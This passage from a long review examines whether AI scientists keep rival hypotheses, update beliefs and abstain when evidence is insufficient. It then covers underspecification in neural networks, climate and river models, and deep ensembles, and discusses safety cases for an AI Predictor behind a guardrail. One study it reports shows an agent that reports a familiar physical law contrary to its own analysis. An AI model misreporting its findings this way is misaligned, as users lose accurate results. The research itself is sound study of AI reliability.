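The argument about C is that training does not reward effects, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. The researchers prove that the exact posterior treats future outcomes alike if they differ only in ways that make no difference to the prior. They require the training process to have the same symmetry, which they acknowledge would be hard to check from outside.

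The safety case also assumes that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over a long series of answers, in which small risks can add up. The definition of danger relies on the posterior's estimate of harm, so a Predictor that misses a hazard the data do not reveal counts as safe. This theorem does not address that case, but guarding against the worst plausible theory is meant to.

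The design is incomplete. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states what sorting facts and claims must achieve but gives no finished method. Its argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that developers build around the Predictor.

### Whether current systems keep rival hypotheses in play

Today's AI scientists are mostly language models with added tools and instructions. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how varied language models' ideas are. They gave 12 models from four providers the text of 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They converted each hypothesis into a vector (a list of numbers) and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that two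 vectors point in the same direction.

| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hypotheses from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of hypotheses from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of distinct hypotheses among ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| The same for ten from ten different models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Consulting ten models instead of one therefore added less than one distinct hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models towards consensus, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The scores may overstate the agreement, because two incompatible hypotheses about the same battery material will use many of the same words.

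Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, avoided that difficulty with puzzles for which they could list every valid hypothesis. In one, a model has to propose causal graphs that fit the results of several interventions. In another, it gets the top view of a stack of blocks and has to propose structures that match it. The researchers asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 for many hypotheses per puzzle. The proposals often fitted the observations, but as the number of valid hypotheses grew, the models repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the valid ones.

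A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a model proposes each valid hypothesis with some probability p, the expected number it finds in N independent tries is

the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ over all the valid hypotheses

Suppose ten hypotheses fit the data. A model that proposes all ten equally often will find an average of 6.5 of them in ten tries. A model that proposes one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time will find an average of only 1.9. Both models give only valid answers, so both would score perfectly on a test that checks one answer at a time. Chen and colleagues improved coverage somewhat by changing how they sampled, but simply drawing more samples improves it slowly.

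An AI scientist also has to change its mind when evidence contradicts its beliefs. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight scientific domains. A language model labelled each step in the agents' records, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained evidence but didn't use it. The agent never updated a belief in 71%, and it revised one after a refutation in only 26%. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agent left evidence unused in 60% of the records and made a claim it never tested in 63%.

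These figures come from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all well behind current models. Some of the unused evidence may not have mattered, since the rate was highest, at 82%, in routine tasks with a known procedure. Still, the pattern was much the same in all three models, although the better ones knew more and made fewer errors carrying out procedures.

A newer test had more mixed results. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws to an agent based on Claude Code. In one world, gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The agent found the altered law in four of five trials, and in one of those it rejected Newton's law because the orbit slowly rotated. In another world, air resistance grows with speed to the power of 1.6. All five of the agent's answers predicted new data well enough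 to pass, but only one had the right law. In one failure, the agent's own analysis gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which resistance is proportional to speed, because that was simpler. A report in McCormick's form would have included both laws. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials and does not conclude that familiarity caused the failures.

Some developers now make agents store their hypotheses explicitly. The system in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) logs how strongly the agent believes each hypothesis from proposal to verdict. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended with the verdict "supported". The researchers point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested its favourites hard enough. People can't tell which from the log, but it at least lets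 them notice the question.

The agent in *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps a population of competing causal models and chooses experiments that separate them. In physics, biology, and chemistry and materials, it gave more accurate explanations and predictions than the agents its developers compared it with. Ríos-García and colleagues had found that the software around a language model accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and concluded that it makes little difference. But they compared two general-purpose designs, neither of which had a separate store of rival hypotheses, so their result does not rule out gains like EvoSCM's.

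### Whether they abstain when they should

To leave a choice to people, a system has to recognise that the evidence does not settle it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this with observationally equivalent cases. It simulates teams of software components in which one component picks the wrong record and the error shows up only several steps later. For some pairs of failures, it hides enough of the logs to make them identical, although a different component was at fault in each. Nobody could identify the faulty component from such a log, so the only justified response is to abstain.

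The researchers gave these logs to five leading language models, with and without an instruction to check whether the evidence supported a single origin. The instruction reduced unjustified answers by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points for three of the models, but the other two still named a single origin in every case. A user may therefore not know whether asking their model to be careful will help.

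*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports similar results for questions that lack necessary information. Leading models answer most solvable questions correctly but abstain on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. A model may notice that something is missing and still give a definite answer. If so, teaching models to detect missing information will not be enough unless they also learn to abstain.

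More reasoning does not reliably help models abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, AbstentionBench, which found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite, so the effect may depend on what the training rewards.

### When the choice reaches people

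Abstaining can also do harm, since the epidemic keeps growing while the officials wait for advice. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Its guardrail will release an answer predicted to reduce the specified harm, but it does not count other harms. A guardrail against toxins might stop a chemist from developing an antidote without counting the harm to patients who need it.

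The researchers accept that situations where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis, and that an agent needs a safe default action to take when its guardrail blocks a plan. This objection applies less to McCormick's proposal, because a report with several models is still an answer that the officials can use the same day. Such a report doesn't help when there is no time to read it, as in balancing a power grid from second to second. In those cases, people can only decide in advance what the system should do when its models disagree.

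People also settle on one story. An official who receives two models may choose the one she already believed, and nineteenth-century physicians held on to the theory that bad air caused disease. Bisht and colleagues reply that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, which has peer review, replication and rivals who gain from finding a mistake. Asking a second AI system provides little of this pressure if it tends to agree with the first. Their reply supports leaving a question to a scientific community that has years to argue about it much more strongly than it supports leaving a decision to one official in week four.

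People are not always better than models at weighing evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested both with a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players try buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then say which one is different. People were right about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, while perfect play would give 67.8%. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions from the evidence they had collected at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to try. In this game at least, the best team would have people choose the tests and a model interpret the results.

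*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a related division of work, in which scientists choose which hypotheses to pursue and the system writes the code and runs the analyses. The system also has an autonomous mode, in which it chooses the hypotheses itself.

A programmer could also build a Predictor into a system that has goals, even though the Predictor itself has none. The programmer could write a loop that lists a thousand plans, gets the probability that each will achieve some goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges this, and LawZero is working on agents of this kind. Choosing the highest of a thousand estimates also makes errors more harmful, because the chosen plan is likely to be one whose chances the Predictor has overestimated.

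Defenders reply that the goal would then be written in readable code instead of hidden in a network's weights, and that a guardrail could check every action before the agent takes it. This would considerably help a developer who wants a safe agent, but it would not protect against a developer who removes the guardrail.

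## Recorded cases of models that fitted equally well and then diverged

An agent needs these five policies more if models that fit the same data often make different predictions about something that affects a decision. The two epidemic models were built to differ in this way. Researchers have found similar differences among neural networks, climate simulations and river models, but they have also found many well-fitting models whose predictions still agree under new conditions.

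### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed, a number the programmer sets, determines a neural network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Networks trained with different seeds usually score almost the same on held-out data, so developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. In one case study, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, already trained on about 300 million pictures. They tested all the copies on badly degraded photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the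 average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |

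The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. The standard deviation on pixelated photographs was 2.4 percentage points, which implies a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of 50 copies. Training did not reward accuracy on pixelated photographs, so how well each copy did on them depended on chance. The BiT copies were much more accurate on every test, but their accuracy still varied by up to about 20 times as much on degraded photographs as on ordinary ones.

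Another of their case studies used BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to and 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Within each task, the 100 resulting models scored about equally well on held-out data. They then measured how closely each model's associations between occupations and gender followed the real share of women in those occupations. A correlation of zero would mean a model ignored this stereotype. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task and from 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task. Part of the difference came from the random seed used in the original training. A developer who chose among these models by accuracy would have ended up with a weak or strong stereotype by chance.

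Around the same time, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found an even larger gap. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences was between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. In the ordinary data, two sentences that share all their words usually do mean the same thing, so a copy that only compared words lost almost no accuracy there.

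These networks are old and small by current standards, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studies language models adapted to transcribe speech and compares six training runs that differ only in their seeds. On recordings like those used in training, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they were up to 8.57 points apart. A run's score on the familiar recordings did not predict its score on the unfamiliar ones. Common Voice is also harder, and higher error rates tend to vary more, so the researchers divided the standard deviation across runs by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on easy familiar recordings, 4.7% on hard familiar ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters more than difficulty.

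Three runs of an eight-billion-parameter speech model with different seeds gave ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points. This divergence is smaller, but three runs normally cover a narrower range than six, so it is weak evidence that larger models diverge less.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. If the scores of each type of model vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Two equally good types will then appear to differ by two points or more about 16% of the time.

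### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. His description could predict where a planet would be, but not how an apple would fall or how a spacecraft would move when it fired its engine. Isaac Newton's law of gravity covers all of these. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

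After training on ten million simulated solar systems, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) predicted the positions of planets in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay still.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test on simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers, to find what law the network's predictions implied. The correct law is

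force ∝ m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. The network and Newton's law therefore agree about where planets go but imply completely different forces.

A similar test on the board game Othello suggests why. The networks almost always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but their wrong boards frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. To predict the next move, the networks had needed to learn only the features of the board that determine which moves are legal.

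The test of forces is difficult because a planet's path barely depends on its own mass, so the network could not have learned m₂ from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program's predictions implied Newton's law in all five samples. But this program had information that the network lacked. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the paths, and again got a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ. The failure therefore seems real, although the comparison with the program exaggerates it.

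*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only partly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

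This improved the predictions, but what the networks learned depended on how much of the past they could see. The researchers tried to read certain quantities from each network's internal activity with a simple linear formula:

| | Sees the last 2 positions | Sees the last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| How well the force can be read (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| How well the shape of the ellipse can be read (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

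A network given two positions has to work out how the planet is accelerating, as Newton would, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would. The networks given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by predictive accuracy would therefore choose the Keplerian network, whose method would fail for a spacecraft that fired its engine and left its ellipse.

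Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in such cases but did not test it. Their evidence is also indirect. All their simulated stars had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Also, a network does not necessarily use a quantity that can be read from its activity.

### Video models that learned a law and then failed to apply it

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present stronger counter-evidence in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* They trained six video models to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The models learned only from videos and the recorded motion of the ceiling, with no equations of motion.

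On 400 unseen cases, five of the six models predicted the lamp's horizontal position with an average error of 19 to 26 millimetres. The sixth model's average error was 62 millimetres. One pixel was about 20 millimetres wide. To test whether the five had learned the physics or only what a swinging lamp looks like, the researchers kept the ceiling still and released a lamp from angles of up to 60°. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer to complete a swing from 60° than from 10°, while a simplified pendulum that obeys a linear equation takes the same time from any angle. The longer swing time at wide angles accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos, but all five models reproduced it.

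But they did so only when given two seconds of video of the lamp already swinging. When Li and colleagues gave them a single frame of the lamp held at 60°, only Wan, the most accurate model, made it swing, and only with three of four random seeds. Hunyuan had the second-lowest error on the earthquake videos (22 millimetres against Wan's 19). It had learned the law but could not infer from one frame that the lamp was about to fall, so it left the lamp motionless in mid-air.

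For an agent, this failure is as bad as not knowing the physical law. If a robot sees a tilted object and predicts that it will stay put, the robot will make the wrong decision, even though its world model would have predicted the fall correctly after seeing two seconds of video.

Large language models have already learned Newton's law of gravitation from text, so their difficulty is recognising when it applies. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the orbits of simulated planets and a few force values, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the missing values were poor. Those models are now well out of date. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly found that gravity was inversely proportional to distance rather than to distance squared.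 It had 16 rounds of experiments, whereas the older models could only look at the data they were given. One published example doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 succeeds.

### Climate models that agree about the past

Climate models disagree about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In the latest generation of models, known as CMIP6, it ranges from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Past warming has not settled the value because people have also released aerosols, tiny particles that mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and nobody knows exactly how strong that cooling has been.

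A simplified calculation, which ignores the slow warming of the oceans, shows how the two uncertainties offset each other:

warming = sensitivity × (effect of greenhouse gases − cooling effect of aerosols)

Both effects are in units of one doubling of carbon dioxide, and the numbers are invented.

| | Low-sensitivity model | High-sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.5°C | 5°C |
| Greenhouse gases so far | 0.8 | 0.8 |
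| Aerosols so far | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Greenhouse gases later | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Aerosols later, after cleaner air halves them | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Warming later | 2.5°C | 4.5°C |

In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found this kind of compensation in real models. The models all reproduced twentieth-century warming, but the total human influence on the climate was twice as large in some as in others, and it tended to be weaker in the more sensitive models.

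In CMIP6, a group of models that researchers call the hot models turned out to be very sensitive to carbon dioxide, mainly because of how they represent clouds. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that doubling carbon dioxide leads to 5°C or more of warming in about 20% of CMIP6 models.

Some of them fit the past century well. One was CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity of 5.3°C, which its developers had adjusted to reproduce the long-term warming of the twentieth century. In 2021 Jiang Zhu and colleagues used it to simulate the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The simulated planet was more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation, while geological evidence suggests it was roughly 6°C colder. Comparing the model with the recent record had not revealed this problem.

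A longer temperature record also helped to separate the models, because conditions changed. The worldwide cooling effect of aerosols has been fairly steady since about 1980 while greenhouse gases have kept increasing, so changes in aerosol cooling no longer offset the extra warming in a high-sensitivity model. If greenhouse gases rise by 0.3 units and aerosols stay constant, the low-sensitivity model above warms by 0.75°C and the high-sensitivity one by 1.5°C. In 2020, Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared models with the warming observed since 1981 and found that many of the hot models had warmed too fast. These models therefore fit the whole record less well than the others, although they might have matched the total warming since the nineteenth century.

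The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, traditionally treated all climate models as equally plausible. It stopped doing this for temperature in its sixth assessment (Lange 2022, *Too Hot To Be True*). It used evidence from ancient climates, measurements of the surface and the oceans, and studies of individual physical processes to estimate that climate sensitivity is probably between 2.5°C and 4°C, and very probably between 2°C and 5°C. It then adjusted the models' projections to match past warming and combined them with a simple climate model set to match this sensitivity estimate. For very high emissions, this gave 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century, with a range of 3.3°C to 5.7°C.

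The IPCC gave at least a 90% chance that climate sensitivity is between 2°C and 5°C, which left no more than 10% for all values outside that range. Yet about 20% of the models had sensitivities of 5°C or higher. The share of models that predict an outcome is not the probability of that outcome, because nobody drew the models at random from a list of plausible climates.

The IPCC provided its adjusted projections only for average global temperature and sea level. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, anyone who studies local rainfall or daily extremes still has to use the original models, and many give each one equal weight. Lange noted that two of the five models supplied to a major project on the effects of climate change were hot. One study predicted a mass extinction in the oceans after 18°C of warming by 2300, an outcome that Climate Foresight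 calls extremely unlikely.

Hausfather and colleagues argued in *Climate simulations* (2022) that everyone should follow the IPCC in considering how well climate models reproduce other evidence. One simple way to do this is to leave out the models that warm too quickly. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* instead recommends model averaging, which gives those models less weight but still uses what they get right about other things, such as rainfall patterns.

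Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*, objected to Hausfather's advice. There is good reason to agree with them for worst-case planning. The IPCC did not rule out a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and a city planning a flood barrier may want protection against it. The city should therefore keep the hot models and label them as unlikely, although leaving them out makes sense for a best estimate.

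### Many models of the same river

Hydrologists predict a river's flow with models that represent soil, groundwater and streams using adjustable parameters. They tune these parameters until the simulated flow matches gauge measurements. In the early 1990s the British hydrologist Keith Beven argued that there is usually no single best setting, because very different parameter values, and even different model structures, can match the measurements about equally well. He called this equifinality. He and Andrew Binley proposed keeping all the acceptable settings and weighting their predictions by how well each setting fits the measurements.

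For example, suppose in one model the soil can lose 100 millimetres of water before plants run out, and in another it can lose 200. If no summer in the record dried the soil by more than 80 millimetres, both models predict the same flow on every day of the record. Then comes a drought that could remove 150 millimetres. Under the first model, the river recovers after 100 millimetres of autumn rain, but under the second it takes 150. A water company deciding whether to restrict supplies needs to know which model is right, but it could not have learned this from years of wetter weather.

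Stefan Uhlenbrook and colleagues measured such a divergence in 1999 for the Brugga, a small river in Germany's Black Forest. They ran a standard model with many random parameter settings and kept those that matched ten years of measured flow equally well. Most parameters could vary widely without making the fit worse, and some versions of the model with unrealistic assumptions about how water reaches the river also fit well. They then used the good settings to predict the size of a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any year. The predicted peak ranged from 40 to almost 60 millimetres of water a day over the whole basin (about 18 to nearly 28 cubic metres a second). An engineer who relied on one setting could design a bridge for a flow a third too small. Ten years of ordinary weather contain few large floods, so the parameters that matter most in a flood had little effect on the fit.

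In a 2005 study of the Thames, Robert Wilby used different settings of one model to predict how climate change would affect the river. The choice of setting had relatively little effect on predicted average annual flow compared with the choice of emissions scenario. It affected predicted seasonal flows about as much as the scenario did, especially in winter. The same set of model runs could therefore support a confident estimate of total annual supply but a much less confident one of winter flooding.

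### When equally good models keep agreeing

Researchers who study divergence choose tests that are likely to reveal it. The cases so far therefore show that it happens and how large it can be, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Studies that compare many models on many new datasets are more reassuring.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but those that had done better on the old ones also did better on the new ones. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues tested other changes, including satellite images from new years and regions and wildlife photographs from new cameras. In most cases, a network's accuracy on familiar data predicted its accuracy on new data almost exactly. This held across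 different designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, so networks that were equally accurate on familiar data were usually equally accurate on new data too.

The ImageNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is partly consistent with this. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 were much less accurate on ObjectNet's unusual scenes than on ordinary photographs, but their standard deviation of 0.2 points implies that the best and worst copies were only about one point apart. Their accuracy differed widely only under some of the artificial changes. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a mixture of the two patterns for probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is wrong. Results varied more between seeds as the new data became less familiar, but in every case the probes got worse in the same order, and the drop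 was large. In a run with one seed, the score fell from 0.63 on familiar data to 0.35 on a different kind of task.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, including some artificially degraded pictures and a set of tissue samples from different hospitals. Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2023 that on several real datasets, including the tissue samples, networks that did better in familiar conditions could do worse in new ones. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because they compared a narrow selection of networks, most of which had learned to rely on similar features. Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the tests in which accuracy on new data closely tracks accuracy on old data can't show whether a network relies on misleading correlations, because those correlations still hold in the new data.

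An agent also needs more agreement between models than equal accuracy guarantees. Two networks that are each correct on 90% of new cases can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if their errors fall on different cases. Two hospitals that use different networks will then treat different patients, although a study of overall accuracy would find no difference between the networks.

### What separates the two kinds of case

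Whether the models diverge depends largely on whether a new condition makes them rely on something the old data never tested. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, illustrate this with an object that circles a fixed centre. Under one law, the pull towards the centre weakens with the square of the distance, like gravity. Under another, it grows in proportion to the distance, like a spring's. If both pulls have strength 1 at distance 1, and the object starts there at the right speed, both laws predict exactly the same circle, so no recording of it, however long or precise, would distinguish them.

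If the object is instead released from rest at distance 2, the pull is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted distances differ by 0.138. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.1, someone who considers the laws equally probable and guesses from one release will be wrong about 25% of the time. Ten releases would reduce this to about 1.5%, while ten more recordings of the circle would leave it at 50%.

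Yuan and Liu prove that, for a broad class of possible laws, some procedure can find the true one to any desired accuracy if and only if every two different laws predict different results for at least one permitted experiment. This explains several of the cases above. Before about 1980, aerosols and greenhouse gases increased together, so the total warming fitted both high and low sensitivity. In the Brugga, ten years of ordinary flow revealed little about what happens in an extreme flood. But new photographs of the same kinds of objects mostly test the same features as the old ones, which is why Recht's and Miller's networks diverged little.

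The data in the orbit experiment did rule out a spring-like pull. The planets followed ellipses of many shapes and sizes with the star to one side of the centre, and a spring-like pull would have put it exactly at the centre. The network did not infer a law from the data because its training rewarded only correct positions, and it could predict those without one. An agent's designers can therefore have enough data to identify the right model and still end up with a network that behaves like a wrong one.

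Li's video models show that a small trace in the data can be enough. In the training videos, wide swings always behaved slightly differently from narrow ones, and the pictures contained almost no noise, so a model that didn't capture the difference would have made slightly worse predictions. By contrast, being bad at pixelated photographs did not make the copies of ResNet-50 perform any worse in training.

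Even when every pair of laws can be told apart, learning one without knowing its general form may take an impractical amount of data. Yuan and Liu calculate the cost for laws about which the learner knows only that they do not change too abruptly. If the law depends on d quantities, the cost of reaching an average squared error of ε grows in proportion to

1/ε^((d + 4)/2)

An agent needs eight times as many experiments to halve the error if the law depends on two quantities, and 128 times as many if it depends on ten.

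Designers can reduce this problem by building in what they already know. Wang and Priye (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, gave a network some general physical structure, such as a rule that friction can only remove energy, and let it learn the details of each system from data. It predicted the results of interventions that were missing from its training data 2 to 17 times better than a linear model did. But this worked only when the designers had specified which of the model's parameters an intervention would change. Without that specification, the errors were seven to a billion times as large as under familiar conditions.

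## Whether ensembles disagree where it matters

An agent can allow for disagreement among well-fitting models only if its sample includes models that disagree. Averaging over models, guarding against the worst plausible one and choosing experiments all depend on such a sample. For neural networks, the usual sample is a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. People tend to assume that the data leave a question open where the networks disagree and settle it where they agree. The assumption about agreement failed for McCormick's networks, whose average prediction about Mendel's second cross had an error about five times as large as the disagreement among them.

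### Training an ensemble and measuring its disagreement

Deep ensembles became a standard way to estimate uncertainty after Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published a short recipe:

1. Use a network that outputs probabilities or, when predicting a number, a mean and a variance.
2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, which rewards true probabilities.
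3. Repeat this with new random starting weights and a new random order of the data. Five networks are the default.
4. Average the networks' predictions, with equal weights.

Many older methods train each ensemble member on a random resample of the data, which makes the members differ more. But a resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. So they trained every network on all the data, and the members differ only because of randomness in training.

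The usual measure of disagreement compares two entropies:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

Suppose one network gives a 90% chance that cases will rise after a closure, and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks had given 50%, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

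Researchers usually call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about which model is right) and the rest aleatoric uncertainty (chance in the outcome itself). If one of the two networks is right and both are equally probable, 0.53 bits is also the expected information gain from observing case outcomes. An agent can therefore use disagreement to choose experiments, provided its ensemble resembles a posterior.

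### How close an ensemble comes to a posterior

An ensemble averages over a handful of weight settings that fit the data well, whereas an exact Bayesian average would include every possible setting of the network's weights. Training often penalises large weights, which has the same effect as a prior that favours small ones, so each member ends up near a peak of the posterior. The ensemble therefore averages over a few peaks without accounting for how high or wide they are.

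*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging, but with a prior that is itself fitted to the data. This may help explain why they predict well. It gives less reason to trust their disagreement, because a prior fitted to the data need not preserve models that differ only where there are no data.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compared deep ensembles with something close to the real posterior. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws settings of the weights from the posterior itself if it runs for long enough. This takes too much computation for practical use. It ran on 512 specialised chips, and one small image dataset took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The ensembles' predictions still clearly differed from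 this benchmark, but they were closer to it than those of standard variational inference, which fits a simple bell-shaped distribution around one solution.

### Where ensembles have worked

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large test of combined models. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them, at first by taking the mean and later the median. In a 2022 paper, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Of the 27 individual models that took part throughout, about a third were no more accurate than a naive baseline. Errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead.

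The groups used different data, code and assumptions, so some of their errors cancelled out, but others did not. In 2024 Velma Lopez and colleagues evaluated the hub's forecasts of cases and found that combined forecasts again did best overall. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, when planners most needed a warning, the forecasters' 95% ranges contained the actual number of cases less than half the time.

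In the classic comparison for neural networks, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted test photographs in 16 ways at five strengths and checked whether the networks stayed calibrated. A calibrated network is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. Ensembles of ten networks were the most accurate on distorted photographs and had the smallest calibration errors under strong distortion. Five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Temperature scaling, which takes less compute, adjusts one network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on ordinary photographs but worse as the distortion increased.

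Some recent tests also favour ensembles. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used them to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulations of a changing climate. As the climate moved away from the training data, the forecasts got worse and the networks disagreed more, so the disagreement was a useful warning, but the networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became less reliable. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (Farris, Telari and colleagues, 2025) found that ensembles did better than variational Bayesian networks on most measures when modelling how atoms interact.

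### Why near-exact averaging failed on distorted pictures

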